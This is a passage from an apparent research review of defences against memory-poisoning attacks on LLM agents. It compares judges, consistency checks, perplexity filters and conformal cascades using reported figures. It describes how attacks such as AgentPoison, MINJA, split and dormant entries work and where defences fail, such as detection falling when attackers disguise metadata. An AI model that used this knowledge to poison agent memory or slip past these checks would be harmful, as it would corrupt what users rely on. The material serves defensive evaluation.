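| None | Stores everything | 62.55 | 45.37 | 51.73 | 76.72 |
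| Combined defence | Consistency check, novelty filter and source weighting | 10.70 | 3.94 | 11.64 | 14.16 |
| Judge | Language model scores each candidate | 17.84 | 12.11 | 22.42 | 19.23 |
| Consistency check | Code looks for conflicts with stored memories | 20.09 | 4.77 | 22.54 | 27.80 |
| Memory sanitisation | Cleans the candidate, then scores it | 27.27 | 8.36 | 29.80 | 36.99 |
| PromptGuard | Small classifier for prompt injection | 27.65 | 12.57 | 30.38 | 35.11 |
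| EraseAndCheck | Erases suspicious passages, then rechecks | 27.67 | 10.78 | 30.49 | 36.12 |
| SmoothLLM | Judges six slightly altered copies | 28.13 | 9.24 | 31.35 | 37.55 |
| Modified perplexity filter | Adds novelty and changes of meaning | 30.47 | 20.72 | 28.12 | 36.97 |
| Input moderation | Screens text before storage | 30.82 | 14.74 | 31.63 | 39.63 |
| Novelty filter | Code refuses unusual entries | 43.39 | 41.07 | 20.41 | 54.07 |
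| Source weighting | Ranks doubtful sources lower at retrieval | 52.42 | 43.70 | 17.04 | 71.79 |
| Perplexity filter | Refuses surprising text | 58.64 | 50.49 | 45.18 | 68.75 |

The judge had the lowest overall rate of any single defence, but it was only slightly ahead of the consistency check, which makes no model calls. The check compares a candidate with each trusted memory and computes a risk:

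risk = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here a is the overlap in wording between the candidate and a trusted memory, s indicates whether they disagree on something like an email address or domain, and u indicates whether the candidate uses words such as "replace" or "switch". The code calculates the risk against each trusted memory and refuses the candidate if the highest risk is above 0.58. Suppose the store holds the colleague's old address, and candidate (c), the new address, has a 60% overlap in wording with it. The risk is 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62 even without any update words, so the code refuses the candidate. It would also refuse a genuine change of address worded the same way. Candidate (b), the request for French, would pass as long as the store held nothing similar.

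This design explains the 4.77% on direct attacks, many of which overwrite a stored memory. The judge may have missed some of these conflicts because it saw only a shortened summary of the store. The ranking reverses on dormant attacks, where a conditional rule may not conflict with any stored memory. Code that looks for conflicts then has little to find, but a language model can recognise a suspicious instruction by its meaning.

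Gao and colleagues argue that write-time defences have a structural blind spot for both split and dormant attacks. The judge's results support this for split attacks, but less clearly for dormant ones. Compared with no defence, the judge cut corruption by 73% on direct attacks, 75% on dormant attacks and 57% on split ones. A dormant entry takes effect later, but its text can still reveal what it will do. Each part of a split attack can be harmless when read alone. On split attacks, the judge and the consistency check did almost equally well. Source weighting did better than both, at 17.04%, probably because the attack can fail if just one part is pushed out of the three retrieved memories.

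The judge's overall lead also depends on the mix of cases, half of which are dormant. With the three levels weighted equally, the judge is at 17.9% and the consistency check is at 18.4%. Gao and colleagues also published averages that weight each family of similar cases equally, so that a scenario with many variants doesn't count more than others. By that measure the judge's lead is larger, at 14.48% against 18.48%. An assistant that mostly faces false facts would do better with the consistency check.

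The combined defence, which doesn't use a language model, did better than the judge at every level. Nobody has tested the judge together with the consistency check, although they seem to catch different attacks. A stronger judge might also have done better on its own, since larger models stopped far more attacks than an 8-billion-parameter one under AM-Sentry's strictest policy.

### What clean accuracy can't show

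Clean accuracy is the share of tasks that agents answer correctly when no hostile entry is present. It was 94.40% with no defence and 93.81% with the judge, a seemingly negligible drop. A large drop can indicate that a filter removes a lot of ordinary background information. The standard perplexity filter lowered clean accuracy to 61.28%.

Clean accuracy doesn't measure whether a defence rejects legitimate updates, because the clean runs contain only the background memories and no later changes to them. The consistency check and novelty filter admit those background memories without inspecting them. A version of either filter that refused every later update would therefore have the same clean accuracy as no defence, apart from random variation, and would appear to perform extremely well against attacks.

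The test used on the reject-everything control described earlier would fill this gap. Gao and colleagues removed a necessary piece of information from the background and supplied it later as a legitimate update. But the paper reports this test only for the control, so it isn't known how many legitimate updates the judge or the combined defence would accept.

The missing figure could be large, because the judge screens for operational and routing changes, which include genuine changes of address. The novelty filter in the combined defence has a similar problem. Its risk score is 0.55 times the share of unfamiliar words, plus 0.25 for unfamiliar addresses or domains and 0.20 for suspicious external markers, and it refuses anything above 0.68. If a note about a new supplier contains an unfamiliar email address and 90% of its words are unfamiliar, it scores 0.745 and the filter refuses it, even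 though an email assistant needs to store such notes.

The 85% target implies that a judge could refuse about 15% of legitimate memories, but Gao and colleagues don't report how many it refused. The small change in clean accuracy suggests that it refused few of the background memories that the tasks needed.

### Auditors that inspect retrieved memories

Several papers compare their own defence with an "LLM auditor", but the term refers to quite different checks. In *MemMorph* (2026), GPT-4o-mini inspects each record before storage. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the retrieved memories together and returns a cleaned version.

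Liu and colleagues took their auditor, which acts at retrieval, from *A-MemGuard*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *A-MemGuard* argues that harmful records are hard to detect in isolation because they take effect only in a particular context. It proposes comparing related memories instead, and reports that this cuts attack success by more than 95%. That figure is for the full defence, not the auditor.

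Liu and colleagues tested both on two attacks, AgentPoison and the MINJA query-only attack described earlier. In AgentPoison, the attacker can write a few records directly to memory and uses a trigger phrase to make the agent retrieve them. They ran AgentPoison on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The table shows their results averaged over four agent models. Their own defence, MIND, is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations.

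| Defence | MINJA: injection success | AgentPoison: retrievals with poison | AgentPoison: poison affects agent once retrieved | AgentPoison: wrong answers | Seconds per StrategyQA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 46.7% | 72.8% | 55.9% | 23.1 |
| LLM auditor | 1.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 29.1 |
| Monitor of user requests | 0.5% | 45.6% | 73.8% | 33.5% | 32.2 |
| A-MemGuard | 15.2% | 30.5% | 61.2% | 31.6% | 78.1 |
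| Perplexity filter | 50.7% | 36.1% | 67.6% | 31.8% | 22.3 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 46.5% | 46.1% | 76.8% | 31.6% | 22.2 |
| MIND | 4.3% | 19.6% | 33.9% | 31.3% | 23.1 |

Against MINJA, the two defences in which a language model reads text for signs of harm did best, and the perplexity filter did nothing. The filter flags surprising text, but MINJA's false explanations are ordinary, fluent sentences. The request monitor, also a language model, reads the user's requests but not the memories. It stopped nearly all MINJA injections but hardly affected AgentPoison, whose records don't arrive through user requests.

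The auditor's results against AgentPoison varied widely with the agent model. With Qwen3 8B, the auditor reduced the share of retrievals that returned poisoned records from 47.34% to 11.97%. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose slightly, from 44.49% to 47.77%. Liu and colleagues describe the auditor only as a local model, so it's hard to tell how much of this variation came from the auditor itself.

The DistilBERT classifier barely changed how often poisoned records reached or affected the agent, yet the wrong-answer rate fell by about 24 percentage points. The auditor was much more effective against the attack but had the most wrong answers of any defence. It may have deleted useful passages along with the poison, but without its detection rate or false positive rate, this is only a guess.

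Comparing memories with one another can also remove many legitimate ones. *MAFIA* (2026), which presents a newer query-only attack on medical records, found that A-MemGuard detected 75.6% of the poisoned memories that the agent retrieved but had a false positive rate of 44.9%, which means an agent would lose almost half of its legitimate memories.

### A judge with a calibrated threshold

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, describes a judge cascade designed to control false positives. It checks the four memories that an agent retrieves for a query. The check has two parts, and the one that takes less compute runs first.

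1. Code looks at who wrote the four memories, when, and in which context. If several share a writer, were written close together and have the same context tag, the code flags the batch without a model call.
2. Otherwise, a language model reads each memory separately, with the same information about its origin, and answers YES if it seems malicious. The system takes the highest of the four probabilities of YES and flags the batch if it exceeds a threshold.

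The threshold comes from running the judge on N clean batches. The method, called conformal calibration, sets it so that a new clean batch rarely scores higher:

probability of flagging a clean batch ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the limit on false positives is about 8.2%. It holds for any judge model, provided that new clean batches resemble those used for calibration, but it doesn't ensure that the judge catches anything.

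Deshmukh and colleagues tested four models on two attacks, one based on MINJA, that plant several related entries. They ran each model with three retrieval systems and four datasets. The table shows the share of poisoned batches detected and the share of clean batches that the full cascade wrongly flagged.

| Model | Judge alone | Full cascade | Cascade false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 99% | 12.2% |
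| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 6.4% |

Mistral gave probabilities close to 1 even for clean memories, so calibration set the threshold to 1.0 and the judge never flagged anything. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in contrast, seldom answered YES, so a larger model didn't help here.

The judge added almost nothing to the cascade, because the metadata check alone also detected 99%. That result is limited, because the study covers only attacks whose entries share writers, times and context tags, the three features the check measures. It excludes attacks with a single planted entry. Detection fell to 73% or 87% when the attack disguised one of these features, and to 47% when it disguised all three. The check might also work poorly in a private store, where one user's legitimate memories share a writer and often come from the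 same session.

The cascade's average false positive rate, 9.6%, is above the judge's 8.2% limit because the metadata check adds its own false positives. The check's threshold allows it to flag about 5% of clean batches.

Deshmukh and colleagues also report that the cascade avoids 67.8% of calls to the judge, but this figure depends on the test data, which had 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones for each combination. If the metadata check catches 99% of the poisoned batches and flags 5% of the clean ones, about two thirds of all batches never reach the judge, which matches the reported figure. In normal use nearly every batch is clean, so the cascade would avoid only about 5% of calls.

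### The cost of a write-time judge in normal use

None of these studies measured how a write-time judge treats ordinary conversations. *The Price of Safety* measured this but ran no attacks. Its judge blocked 0.4% of harmless turns. The judge used the same model as the agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and made one short call per turn, which added 1.5% to the tokens the agent already used for extraction and answering.

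The 0.4% rate reflects the judge blocking the same three of 750 turns in each of three runs. With only three distinct blocked turns, the true rate for similar conversations could be as high as about 1.2%. The test used long personal chats between two people, which probably contain fewer instructions and changed addresses than an office inbox.

The agent's answers were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the judge than without it, but the study doesn't report this as a benefit. Blocking a turn changes every memory extracted afterwards, and accuracy in one conversation changed by 6 and 9 points with two other filters that never blocked anything. With this much random variation, the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points.

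### Differences between the studies

| Work | When the judge acts | Attacks | Effect of the judge | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Before storage | Direct, split and dormant | Corruption fell from 62.55% to 17.84% | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | At retrieval | MINJA and AgentPoison | MINJA injection fell from 49.7% to 1.2% | Not reported |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | At retrieval | Several related entries | Judge alone detected 38% of poisoned batches on average | Limit of 8.2% for the judge, 9.6% measured for the cascade |
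| *The Price of Safety* | Before extraction | None | Not tested | 0.4% of turns |

These results can't be ranked because the studies measure different things. Corruption is a share of the agent's answers, injection success is a share of attack queries, and detection in MemShield is a share of retrieved batches. The false positive rates aren't comparable either. If errors on the four memories in a batch were independent, a rate of 9.6% per batch would be about 2.5% per memory, but that still can't be compared with 0.4% per conversation turn, because most turns contain nothing a judge would flag.

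The starting points differ as well. MemPoison's 62.55% comes from simple stores that retrieve memories by shared words. Gao and colleagues also attacked Mem0 without a defence, with 500 unrelated memories in the store. When Mem0 searched by meaning, the attack corrupted about 21% of answers, close to the rate with the judge in the main test. Adding a judge to such a system could help much less than the table suggests, but nobody measured this.

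The judges also received different information, from a single conversation turn in *The Price of Safety* to a memory along with its writer, time and context in the study by Deshmukh and colleagues. Apart from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, all the named judge models were small or inexpensive, so the results may understate what a current frontier model could do.

The benchmarks also leave out some attacks that a judge could not stop by checking entries one at a time. The MemForm benchmark, by Pan and colleagues, includes attacks of this kind, in which every stored experience is genuine and successful. The attack changes only which experiences the agent keeps or the order in which it consolidates them, and this can be enough to change the agent's later behaviour. The defences they tested gave only partial protection, which varied with the kind of attack.
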